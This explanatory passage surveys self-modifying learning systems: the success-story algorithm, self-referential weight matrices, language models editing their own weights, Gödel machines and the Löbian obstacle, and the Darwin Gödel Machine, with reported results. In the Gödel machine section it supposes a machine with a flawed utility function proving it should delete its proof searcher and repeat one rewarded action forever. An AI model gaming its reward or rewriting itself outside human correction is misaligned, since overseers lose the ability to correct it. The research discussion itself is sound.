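Liu and colleagues tested EvoX against three other systems on 196 tasks. With either of two language models, EvoX had the best or joint-best average on at least 11 of 14 mathematics and systems problems. On 172 computer science problems, its median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best competitor. The systems also differ in other ways, so a test on a single geometry problem better isolates the effect of evolving the strategy. In that test, EvoX started from several fixed strategies, and each time it kept improving after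 the fixed version leveled off. On some other tasks, though, a strong language model made substantial progress even with randomly chosen parents.

EvoX evolves the search strategy, but the types of change the strategy can request are fixed: small refinements, structural redesigns and unrestricted edits. A model writes task-specific prompts for each type before the run. The language models, the test that scores solutions and the formula that scores strategies also stay fixed. Later systems make an agent's whole codebase heritable.

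## Can a learning system rewrite its own learning rule?

Evolved operators change how offspring differ from their parents, whereas a learning rule changes a single system during its lifetime in response to experience. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, a fixed procedure for adjusting their weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then shifts the weights to reduce that error.

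Meta-learning, or learning to learn, adjusts the learning rule as well as the weights. It usually has two levels. An inner learner changes its weights to do a task, and an outer learner tunes the inner one's settings, such as the size of its updates. A person still writes the outer learner's rule, which stays fixed. A self-referential learner combines the two levels. Its weights determine how those same weights change, so one change can affect all later ones.

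An early design of this kind is the recurrent network in Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993). Every weight has an address, and the network can use its outputs to select a weight, read it and overwrite it. It can also change the weights that control this reading and writing. Schmidhuber concluded that a network could in principle improve its own learning algorithm, but he still relied on a gradient method to train it initially.

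### The success-story algorithm

A system that can rewrite its own learning rule may make it worse. The Gödel machine guards against this by requiring a proof that each change is an improvement before making it. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) instead describes a learner that makes changes freely and undoes those that later reward does not justify.

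The learner has one long life and receives occasional rewards. Before it changes its policy, the rules by which it chooses actions, the program saves the parts that are about to change. From time to time, the program also runs a check:

1. It calculates the average reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint, and the same average since the checkpoint before that. If there is no earlier checkpoint, it uses the start of the learner's life.
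2. If the first average is higher, the program keeps the latest changes and sets a new checkpoint.
3. Otherwise, it restores the policy as it was at the latest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint and repeats the comparison with the ones that remain.

Let R(t) be the total reward by time t, and let t₁ to tₘ be the checkpoints that survive the check. They then satisfy

$$\frac{R(t)}{t}<\frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1}<\dots<\frac{R(t)-R(t_m)}{t-t_m}$$

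Suppose a learner has earned 10 units of reward by time 100, when it sets its first checkpoint and makes change A. It makes change B right after the check at time 200.

| Time of check | Total reward | Average since latest checkpoint | Average since the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 30/200 = 0.15 | A stays |
| 300 | 45 | 15/100 = 0.15 | 35/200 = 0.175 | The program undoes B |
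| 300, repeated | 45 | 35/200 = 0.175 | 45/300 = 0.15 | A stays |

Whether B survives depends on when the check happens. Suppose the learner skips the check at time 300 and makes change C, which works only because of B and earns 40 units by time 400. The total is then 85. The average is 0.275 since time 200, 0.25 since time 100 and 0.21 since the start, so all three changes survive. B gets credit for making C possible, much as a trait gets credit for what it makes possible under second-order selection.

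The test relies on a single history, so if the tasks happen to become easier just after a harmful change, that change survives until a later check exposes it. Schmidhuber and colleagues also don't guarantee how fast the learner will improve, and the method helps little when reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

In a maze experiment, the learner searched for programs that led to a growing list of goals, and after each success it made the instructions in the successful program more likely. Adding the check that undoes changes cut the steps needed over a whole run from 1.82 million to 0.87 million, and the learner kept only about 6% of its changes. After finding the fifth goal, for example, the learner was too strongly biased toward the shortest solution to that problem, and undoing some of the bias made the sixth goal easier to find.

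### Learning when to learn

In the maze experiment, a person had written the procedure that changed the policy. Schmidhuber and colleagues also built a version in which this procedure was part of the policy. The policy was a table of probabilities for choosing among seven instructions. Five of them did arithmetic, moved numbers or jumped back to the start. The sixth raised a chosen probability by 15%, and the seventh ended a series of such changes and began the countdown to the next check. Because the table also held the probabilities of these last two instructions, the learner could change how often it modified itself and which parts it modified.

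The general design lets the policy set the length of the countdown, so the learner can postpone its own evaluation. In the experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed the countdown at five rewards.

The learner had to compute a series of formulas, from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸. It could compute the last one almost perfectly after about 10⁸ trials, while Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would need 10¹⁷. This comparison favors the learner because it had practiced on easier formulas first. About 200 of its roughly 500,000 self-modifications remained at the end.

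The learner began modifying itself much more often soon after the start, then did so less often once there was little left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues compare this to Schwefel's self-adaptive mutation rates, but note that the learner could also concentrate its changes on promising parts of the policy. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much the learner used self-modification to improve the way it modified itself.

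The designers still fixed the rewards, the instructions and the check. They also set a minimum of about 0.001 for every probability. Without that limit, the learner could have made self-modification so unlikely that it effectively stopped, like a bit string whose inherited mutation rate has reached zero.

### A matrix that updates itself

A network layer with N inputs and N outputs has N² weights, so controlling all of them with only N outputs is difficult. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, solved this by multiplying short lists of numbers to make a full table of changes. At each step, the weight matrix W receives an input x and produces four things: an output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. It then updates itself:

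$$y_t,k_t,q_t,\beta_t=W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\sigma(\beta_t)\,\bigl[W_{t-1}\phi(q_t)-W_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\bigr]\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

The function φ turns a list into positive numbers that add up to one, so multiplying W by φ(k) gives a weighted average of W's columns. The function σ converts β to a number between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. The key selects what to change, the query selects the target, and the learning rate determines how far to move toward it. If φ(k) selects a single column and σ(β) is 0.1, that column moves a tenth of the way toward the average chosen by the query, so a weight of 2 with a target of 5 becomes 2.3.

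The matrix can change the parts of itself that produce the key, the query and the learning rate. But gradient descent still trains the starting matrix W₀ from outside, and W₀ determines how the self-modification begins. The update equation is also written by hand and never changes.

Irie and colleagues compared this matrix with DeltaNet, in which one matrix with fixed weights rewrites another. The networks had to sort images into five categories after seeing a few labeled examples. In the last test, the images switched partway through from handwritten characters to photographs:

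| Test on photographs | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| One example per category | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Five examples per category | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| After the switch from characters | 50.4% | 53.3% |

Self-reference gave no advantage when there was only one kind of task, but it helped by about three points when the task changed during the run. This matches the expected benefit, since DeltaNet can't change how it adapts.

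Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, show that a sufficiently large network with fixed weights can store a self-referential network's weights in its memory and reproduce everything that network does. Self-reference adds no new abilities if an outside method trains the starting values of both networks, though it may make some abilities easier to learn.

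Later work also relied on outside training. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the matrix to build networks that learn from a continuing series of tasks, but gradient descent still sets W₀.

### More running time for better learners

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to do without outside training. Their method starts with a randomly initialized self-referential network in an archive, which stores earlier versions. The program repeatedly picks a network from the archive, runs it on the task while it modifies itself, and adds the changed version to the archive. Networks with a higher average reward get more running time. The program never adds noise to the weights or calculates a gradient, so every new version comes from a network's own changes.

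This resembles autoconstruction, except that a later version of the network takes the place of a child. It differs from the success-story algorithm, which follows a single history and can only return to earlier states in that history.

The first test was a choice between two levers, one of which always gave a reward. The self-modifying networks learned to choose it after about 40 rounds, no faster than hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result. The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The networks improved faster than hill climbing and learned to keep the pole balanced for about 100 steps. When the experimenters swapped the two levers at random times, the networks learned to switch too, as long as they received the reward as an input.

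Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that in the pole task, selection favored good ways of self-modifying as well as good policies. But the comparison does not rule out that the networks' changes suited the task better than random noise from the start. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also leave open whether a rule for allocating running time is itself a simple outer optimizer.

Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, asked when plain selection can improve not only a solution but also the way it improves, and the way that improves in turn. In their model, an individual is a list of numbers x⁰, x¹, …, xⁿ, and only x⁰ counts as fitness. Each generation, every number except the last changes by the one above it plus some noise:

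$$x^i_{t+1}=x^i_t+x^{i+1}_t+\text{noise}$$

The numbers work like position, speed and acceleration. Without noise, an individual that starts at (10, 1, 0) reaches position 11 after one generation and 12 after two, while one that starts at (9.5, 1, 1) reaches 10.5 and then 12.5. The second individual's line takes the lead only after two generations, so if the program keeps only the fittest individual, that line dies out before its acceleration can help.

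Lu and colleagues proved that, for acceleration and every level above it, a larger value increases the expected number of descendants if the program keeps more than one survivor, but not if it keeps only one. Population-based selection can therefore favor several levels of meta-learning without a separate optimizer for each.

In a self-referential version, Lu and colleagues had the last number add its own value to itself each generation, along with noise. Apart from the noise, the number doubles every generation, so fitness grows exponentially. This growth follows directly from the arithmetic, and they warn that such a rule probably wouldn't suit most problems. In forecasting tests, extra levels often helped, but not always. For a sine wave, the average error rose from 0.00094 with two extra levels to 0.012 with three.

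### Language models that edit their own weights

Language models can write instructions for changing themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own training examples and chose settings for the update, but a fixed training procedure still changed the weights. Fan, He and colleagues removed that procedure in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026). They gave an open model with 27 billion weights a set of its graded answers to mathematics problems and a programming environment where it could read and overwrite its weights. The environment blocked gradients and optimizers.

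In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. In the main experiment, the software then tested the finished edit on 256 reserved practice problems, and the model either submitted or withdrew it.

The model submitted edits in three of the first eight sessions. The best edit added 0.5 to a setting in all 48 layers of one type, which, according to the model, made those layers forget earlier text faster. It raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that no session had used, and reduced the share of answers cut off by the length limit from 33.6% to 26.1%. Another edit raised accuracy to 61.3%. The third raised it by 0.5 points, which could be chance.

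However, every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Fan and colleagues report that accuracy only rose from session to session, because each submitted edit replaced the one before it. But the rise depended on the order of the three edits, which scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. In reverse order, the same rule would have made accuracy fall. In evolutionary terms, the sessions produced eight offspring of one parent rather than eight successive generations.

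Fan and colleagues also argue that the ability appears only in larger models. Of three smaller models from the same family, one made no edits and two damaged themselves by adding random noise. But all three had to run slow tests with long answers, and under the same conditions the largest model withdrew its edit. The largest model's successful edits came from sessions with shorter answers, which allowed more tests.

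A repair experiment gives stronger support to the claim about size. Fan and colleagues took a copy of the 27-billion-weight model and overwrote part of one matrix with noise, which reduced its accuracy to 0%. The undamaged model examined the copy, identified the faulty matrix and limited its largest weights, along with some in 19 other matrices. This raised accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model, while the smaller models' repairs restored no accuracy. The change to the faulty matrix alone would have raised the copy's accuracy to 55%.

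### When the next editor inherits the edit

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added the missing inheritance by letting each edited version of the model propose the next edit. It used a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion weights. A fixed outer loop tested each edit on practice questions and kept it if the model answered enough additional questions correctly.

The best of many runs raised accuracy from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems also used to test Promptbreeder, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH500, another mathematics test. Under the more successful setup, runs chosen in advance gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500.

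The original model failed to finish about 90% of its answers, often because it repeated itself, and this is partly why large gains were possible. Almost every newly correct answer was one the original model had never finished. Any edit that stopped the repetition could therefore raise the score sharply without improving the model's mathematics.

Ling and colleagues also tested whether inheritance helped by running a version in which the original model proposed every edit and only the model answering the questions changed. This version did about as well on average, so letting the editor change had no clear benefit. Randomly generated edits matched self-editing on GSM8K, with a best score of 32.8% against 31.9%. On MATH500, they brought no improvement with the same number of attempts, while self-editing reached 17.3%. The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than random ones.

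These comparisons used a shuffled list of the model's weight matrices. The largest gains came after Ling and colleagues listed the matrices by layer, but they had not yet tested random search in that setup. With the list ordered by layer, 62% of the model's valid edits changed the first layer, compared with 2.9% when the list was shuffled. The model seems to have often picked whatever came first, which happened to include a useful target. Its explanations were also unreliable, and one was only a sentence about the price of a chair, copied from a practice answer.

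Longer runs did not make the model better at editing. Some of the best versions continued to improve, but over eight more rounds of MATH500 runs, the edits that the outer loop kept did not, on average, change accuracy on separate validation questions.

A more capable editor can do better on the same model. When Ling and colleagues retested an edit by GPT-6 Astra, which had been allowed to analyze the small model's weights with its own code, the edited model scored 49.5% on MATH500. But in *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that leading models could not yet repair language models on a broader set of tasks, or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the language model that makes the edits with a fixed algorithm that edits weights without gradients, including those of language models with up to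 27 billion weights.

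## Can a program prove that a rewrite of itself is an improvement?

The success-story algorithm makes a change first and finds out later whether it helped. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, instead proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. One reason is that when a behavior's value depends on the reward it brings over a whole lifetime, fully testing one candidate uses up the learner's only life, whereas a proof may predict the outcome early on. The machines are named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who used formulas that refer to themselves to show that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

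### The parts of the machine

The initial software has two parts that run side by side. The solver does the job at hand, such as controlling a robot, and can be any existing learning method. The proof searcher looks for useful changes to any of the software, including its own code. It searches for a candidate program called *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite, together with a proof about what running that program would achieve.

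Every proof starts from axioms, which the designer writes into the initial software. Besides ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, they describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's stored state
- the initial software itself
- the environment, for example a set of probability distributions that the inputs might follow
- rewards and costs, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11
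- the utility function, which defines the goal

Including the software's own description is not circular, since programs that print their own code already exist. The usual utility function is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,Env\right]$$

Here s is everything the machine has stored, Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward at time τ, and T is the end of the machine's lifetime. E_μ is the average under the probability distribution μ. Searching for proofs takes time, which lowers the expected reward in this formula.

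The searcher can add to a proof only by using an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or recording part of the machine's current memory as a fact, so it can't add an invalid step. An instruction called *check* tests whether the latest theorem has the required form. If it does, *check* changes a bit called *switchbit* from 0 to 1 and transfers control to *switchprog*. The initial software has no other way to set the bit or start a rewrite.

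### The target theorem

The theorem that permits a rewrite compares two futures. In one, the machine runs *switchprog* at a time t₁. In the other, it leaves its software alone and goes on searching. The expected utility of the first must be higher:

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)]\;>\;u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)]$$

The symbol ⊕ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. If too little time remains, *check* does not switch.

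The expected utility of continuing to search includes the benefit of any rewrites the searcher would find later. If waiting would lead to a rewrite good enough to make up for the delay, waiting would have the higher expected utility, and the target theorem would be false. So if the machine has proved the theorem from reliable axioms, no later rewrite is worth waiting for, even if the current improvement is small. Schmidhuber calls a change that passes this test "globally optimal".

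The same comparison covers a rewrite's effect on later rewrites. If a change speeds up the solver but damages the searcher, its gain must outweigh the improvements it rules out. The machine therefore doesn't need a separate level to improve the improver, or another level above that. It could also accept a long period of low reward. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine with a 100-year life proves that it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware.

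This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the available resources and the initial searcher. A mediocre rewrite still counts as globally optimal if the searcher would take too long to find a much better program that may exist. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true, because consistent axioms can still misstate the environment's probabilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the guarantee to a proposed self-improvement program, again only for changes that come with a valid proof.

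A relaxed version of the theorem replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine accepts any rewrite it can prove will not make things worse.

### A toy rewrite

Suppose a machine earns one unit of reward per task, and each task takes 100 steps. Most of those steps go to a subroutine that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one by one. The searcher proposes replacing it with the formula n(n + 1)/2 and proves by induction that the two are equivalent. The formula is right for n = 1, and if it is right for n, adding n + 1 gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula for n + 1. The searcher also proves from the hardware axioms that each task will take 50 steps after the rewrite and that making the rewrite will take 1,000.

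The machine has 900,000 steps left to run. Showing that the new subroutine is better than the old one is easy, but the target theorem also requires comparing a switch now with further search. Suppose the machine can prove that no program could do a task in fewer than 45 steps.

| Choice | Tasks in the remaining 900,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Keep the old subroutine forever | 9,000 |
| Switch now and make no further changes | 17,980 |
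| Keep searching, with a perfect program found immediately | at most 20,000 |
| Keep searching, with nothing found for 200,000 steps | at most about 17,556 |

Proving that the new program is equivalent and faster does not prove the theorem, because waiting would be better if the searcher were about to find an even faster one. If the machine can also prove that its searcher will complete no other proof in the next 200,000 steps, switching now is the better choice, even though a 45-step program may exist. If the machine has fewer than 2,000 steps left to run, the rewrite would take more time than it saved.

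A proof only has to show which of these totals is larger, not calculate them exactly. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth spending a negligible amount of time on, whatever the exact gain.

### What the machine can't prove or doesn't know

A program that accepts only rewrites it can prove are improvements will miss infinitely many true improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) explains that this is unavoidable because a program can list all the provable improvements, but no program can list exactly the true ones.

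Schmidhuber replies that humans face the same limits, and that results about infinitely many possible inputs matter little to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events. The comparison with humans is less convincing, because engineers often adopt changes they have tested but can't prove beneficial. Schmidhuber can answer that a proof may concern expected reward, so it can use a good test result as evidence. But then the axioms must specify how much weight to give that evidence, which is hard for a large program in a messy environment. For this reason, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical certificate in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests.

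The axioms may also be wrong about the world. If they state that a robot's battery lasts ten hours when it lasts five, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a disastrous rewrite. Observations don't necessarily correct the mistake. If the axioms describe the battery's life as certain and the machine records that it ran out early, the proof system contains a contradiction, and in standard logic anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. Schmidhuber's remedy is to state predictions as probabilities, so that a surprising observation need not contradict them. This also allows for faulty hardware. It doesn't help if the environment's true behavior is not among the possibilities the designer included.

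Finding a proof can also take a long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tests programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. With 32 possible instructions, a program of ten instructions gets 1/32¹⁰ of the time, or about one part in 10¹⁵. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the whole search may take about 10¹⁸ steps, which is more than 30 years at a billion steps per second.

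For any given proof-generating program, this slowdown is a constant factor however hard the task, so the searcher is optimal in a sense that computer scientists often use. The machine may eventually prove that a faster searcher is worth installing, but the slow one has to find that proof. Schmidhuber allows other initial searchers and suggests supplying useful theorems as axioms so the machine doesn't have to derive them itself. The slowdown is therefore more a weakness of this initial searcher than of the design as a whole.

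### Trusting the next version

The figure of 17,980 tasks in the toy example is based on the assumption that the new program would make no further changes. If the new program keeps its searcher, the proof must also show that later rewrites won't reduce the total. A formal system can't generally justify the step from "proved" to "true" for its own proofs, so the proof can't conclude that later changes will be beneficial just because the new program will make only changes it has proved beneficial.

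The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "system T proves the statement φ". Then

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\quad\text{then } T\vdash\varphi$$

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. If T could prove this for every φ, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and would therefore prove 0 = 1.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar successors, and described a difficulty that became known as the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, illustrated it with a simple agent that has a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if a valid proof shows that the result will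 be at least as good as the default.

Anyone who trusts the proof system can see that this agent never does worse than its default. To approve a successor of the same kind, the agent would have to repeat that reasoning inside its own proof system, including the trust in that system. Löb's theorem rules this out, so the agent cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously safe successor.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine has the same problem with its current version as with new ones. Its default is to remain a Gödel machine, and it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept any action, and by luck it might accept the best one. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

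In the toy example, the 45-step limit and the 200,000-step wait rule out such luck. The new program can also delete its searcher, which avoids the problem of trusting its own later rewrites. But a machine with an open-ended task may have no such limits, and it stops improving if it deletes its searcher.

The obstacle doesn't contradict the optimality theorem. When asked what would prevent later rewrites from being destructive, Schmidhuber answered that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful for all future self-changes. The proof must indeed show this, but Fallenstein and Soares object that the machine will often be unable to prove it, so the guarantee would hold but apply to few rewrites.

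### Ways around the obstacle

Adding an axiom that the agent's future proofs are true makes the system inconsistent and permits what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. It can prove that if it waits, its unchanged future self will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. In either case the button gets pressed, so waiting is acceptable. The same argument works at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

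A safer approach uses a sequence of proof systems, each of which can prove that the previous one is sound. An agent that starts with system 7 can approve a successor that uses system 6, and so on down to system 0. This allows only seven rewrites, and each successor reasons with a weaker system than its parent.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence that runs in the opposite direction, in which each system can trust the next one about a limited class of statements. These are statements that a condition, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", holds at every time t, where a computer can check the condition for any given t. An agent can then justify an unlimited series of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares adapted the method to total reward, provided that the rewards are computable and later ones count for less. They ran into difficulties when they tried to apply their methods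 to the Gödel machine, and considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with this observation. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that an earlier probabilistic system, designed to get around the obstacle, allowed the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

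The problem may persist even on real computers, which have limited time to search for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed.

### Partial implementations

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Steunebrink and Schmidhuber considered how to build the machine. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink described a full implementation as ongoing work. The planned machine had a solver, a searcher, and a scheduler that divided the computer's time between the other two, and the searcher could rewrite all three.

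Steunebrink had already built a platform called Sleight, on which a running program can inspect and change its own code, its variables and the record of which procedures are active. Sleight divides execution into very small blocks and lets the program inspect itself between them, which gave it about 50 million chances per second on an ordinary desktop computer. A program could easily disable itself but could not crash the system that ran it.

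Sleight gives a program access to its own code, but it does not solve the problem of proving that a rewrite is an improvement. Automated reasoning usually assumes that its subject doesn't change, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove facts about code while it is running, including the code searching for the proof. In 2013 Steunebrink was still encoding Sleight's rules for executing programs in a form that a Sleight program could use, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also doubted that anyone could start such a machine and simply wait. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time interacting with self-improving systems as they grew, testing them occasionally and correcting them if necessary.

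### What the designer decides

The designer supplies the first solver, the first searcher, the axioms and the utility function. The hardware protects the clock and the incoming data from being overwritten. A rewrite can change everything else, including the axioms and the utility function, but the machine must use the existing versions to judge the rewrite. It may, for example, replace its axioms with theorems derived from them to save time. It may adopt a new utility function only if it can prove that doing so is better by the old one. According to Schmidhuber, this is why the machine can't switch to a bogus goal that would give it huge rewards for nothing.

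In a Gödel machine, the designer's initial utility function governs every later change for as long as the proofs hold. An evolving population has no such constraint, because any change to the code that makes offspring can spread if its carriers leave enough descendants. But the Gödel machine also preserves any mistakes the designer made in the utility function. If the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may prove that it should delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and repeat that action as fast as it can.

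## How does the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite its own code?

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests a change to its own code before accepting it, but does not require proof that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, in practice, nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another. The researchers released the system in May 2025 and published the paper at the ICLR conference in 2026.

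The individuals in this system are coding agents, each made up of a language model with fixed weights and a scaffold of prompts, tools and control code. The model's output determines the next action, and the scaffold runs the command or changes the file and returns the result to the model. Because the scaffold is an ordinary Python program, an agent that can repair other Python programs can also edit its own scaffold.

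Zhang and colleagues kept the first agent simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing, creating and overwriting whole files.

### One round of self-modification

1. The outer loop draws a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the initial agent.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the log of a problem the parent failed to solve, and the test results. It lists possible improvements, chooses one and describes it as a request to a software engineer.
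3. The parent receives the request as a coding task and makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The outer loop tests this child on coding problems.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the outer loop discards it.

Only part of this variation operator is heritable. The parent's code affects how well a change turns out, but o1 always chooses what to change, following a prompt that Zhang and colleagues wrote. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting agents make their own diagnoses, but found that o1 reasoned better than the other models available at the time.

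The prompt includes a request for improvements that would help with any project and a warning against endless loops. It also gives o1 the hidden tests for the failed problem, so a request could in principle have included the answer. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

A better editing tool, unlike an inherited mutation rate, can raise an agent's own score as well as help it build offspring, so selection on the score can favor the tool directly. This works only if skill at the test problems carries over to self-modification, which Zhang and colleagues call a key assumption.

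### Choosing a parent

Let αᵢ be the share of test problems that agent i solved, and nᵢ the number of its children that can still edit code. The outer loop gives the agent a weight wᵢ and chooses it with probability pᵢ:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i},\qquad p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The first factor favors high scores and rises most steeply around 50%. The second favors agents with few children. For an archive of three agents, the formula gives these values:

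| Agent | Problems solved | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |

B is more than twice as likely as A to become the next parent, although A solved more problems. Before A had any children, its probability of becoming the next parent was 61%. A's first working child reduced its weight to 0.25, slightly below B's.

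Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of selection. But the selection formula counts only working children, so an agent whose children are all broken keeps its full weight, and the outer loop keeps choosing it. According to *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the later Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its clade, the branch of the family tree that descends from it.

### Testing the children

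The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a project and a problem description and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

Each child first attempted ten problems. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more. Children that solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked in the archive's top two attempted another 140. This saved money but left most agents' scores uncertain. An agent that solves 40% of such problems in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of scoring more than six percentage points above or below 40% on a set of 60.

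The problems were also less varied than those in the full benchmark. All 200 came from three projects, and 153 of them came from the web framework Django.

The run took about two weeks and produced one new agent in each of its 80 iterations. About 41 of the 80 agents could still edit code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) powered the agents both when they solved problems and when they modified themselves. The run cost about $22,000, mostly for testing, and testing one agent on 60 problems cost about $350.

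A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark whose problems span several programming languages and mostly require writing a single file. The agents solved these problems with OpenAI's cheaper o3-mini but still modified themselves with Claude.

### Results

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, problems used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 problems used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
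| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

On Polyglot, the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5 when Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on the full benchmark. Some shrinkage is likely whenever a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the top score probably reflects luck as well as ability. The SWE-bench score may be somewhat too high for the same reason. OpenHands, a human-designed agent using the same Claude model, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench problems.

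Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, and the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without self-modification, when the first agent made every change, SWE-bench performance still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Improvement in the agents that do the editing can therefore explain at most about 11 points of the full system's gain. Removing the archive hurt performance much more, because one poor change then affected every later agent. The full system also produced working children in 51.3% of attempts, compared with 32.5% for each of the other two versions.

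These comparisons are stronger for Polyglot than for SWE-bench. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 28.0% with a fixed editor is well below the full DGM's usual range. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs on SWE-bench, where the full DGM also cost more than twice as much as the versions with a fixed editor or no archive.

They then tested whether the evolved scaffolds still helped with a different model or benchmark:

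| Evolved on | Tested with | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

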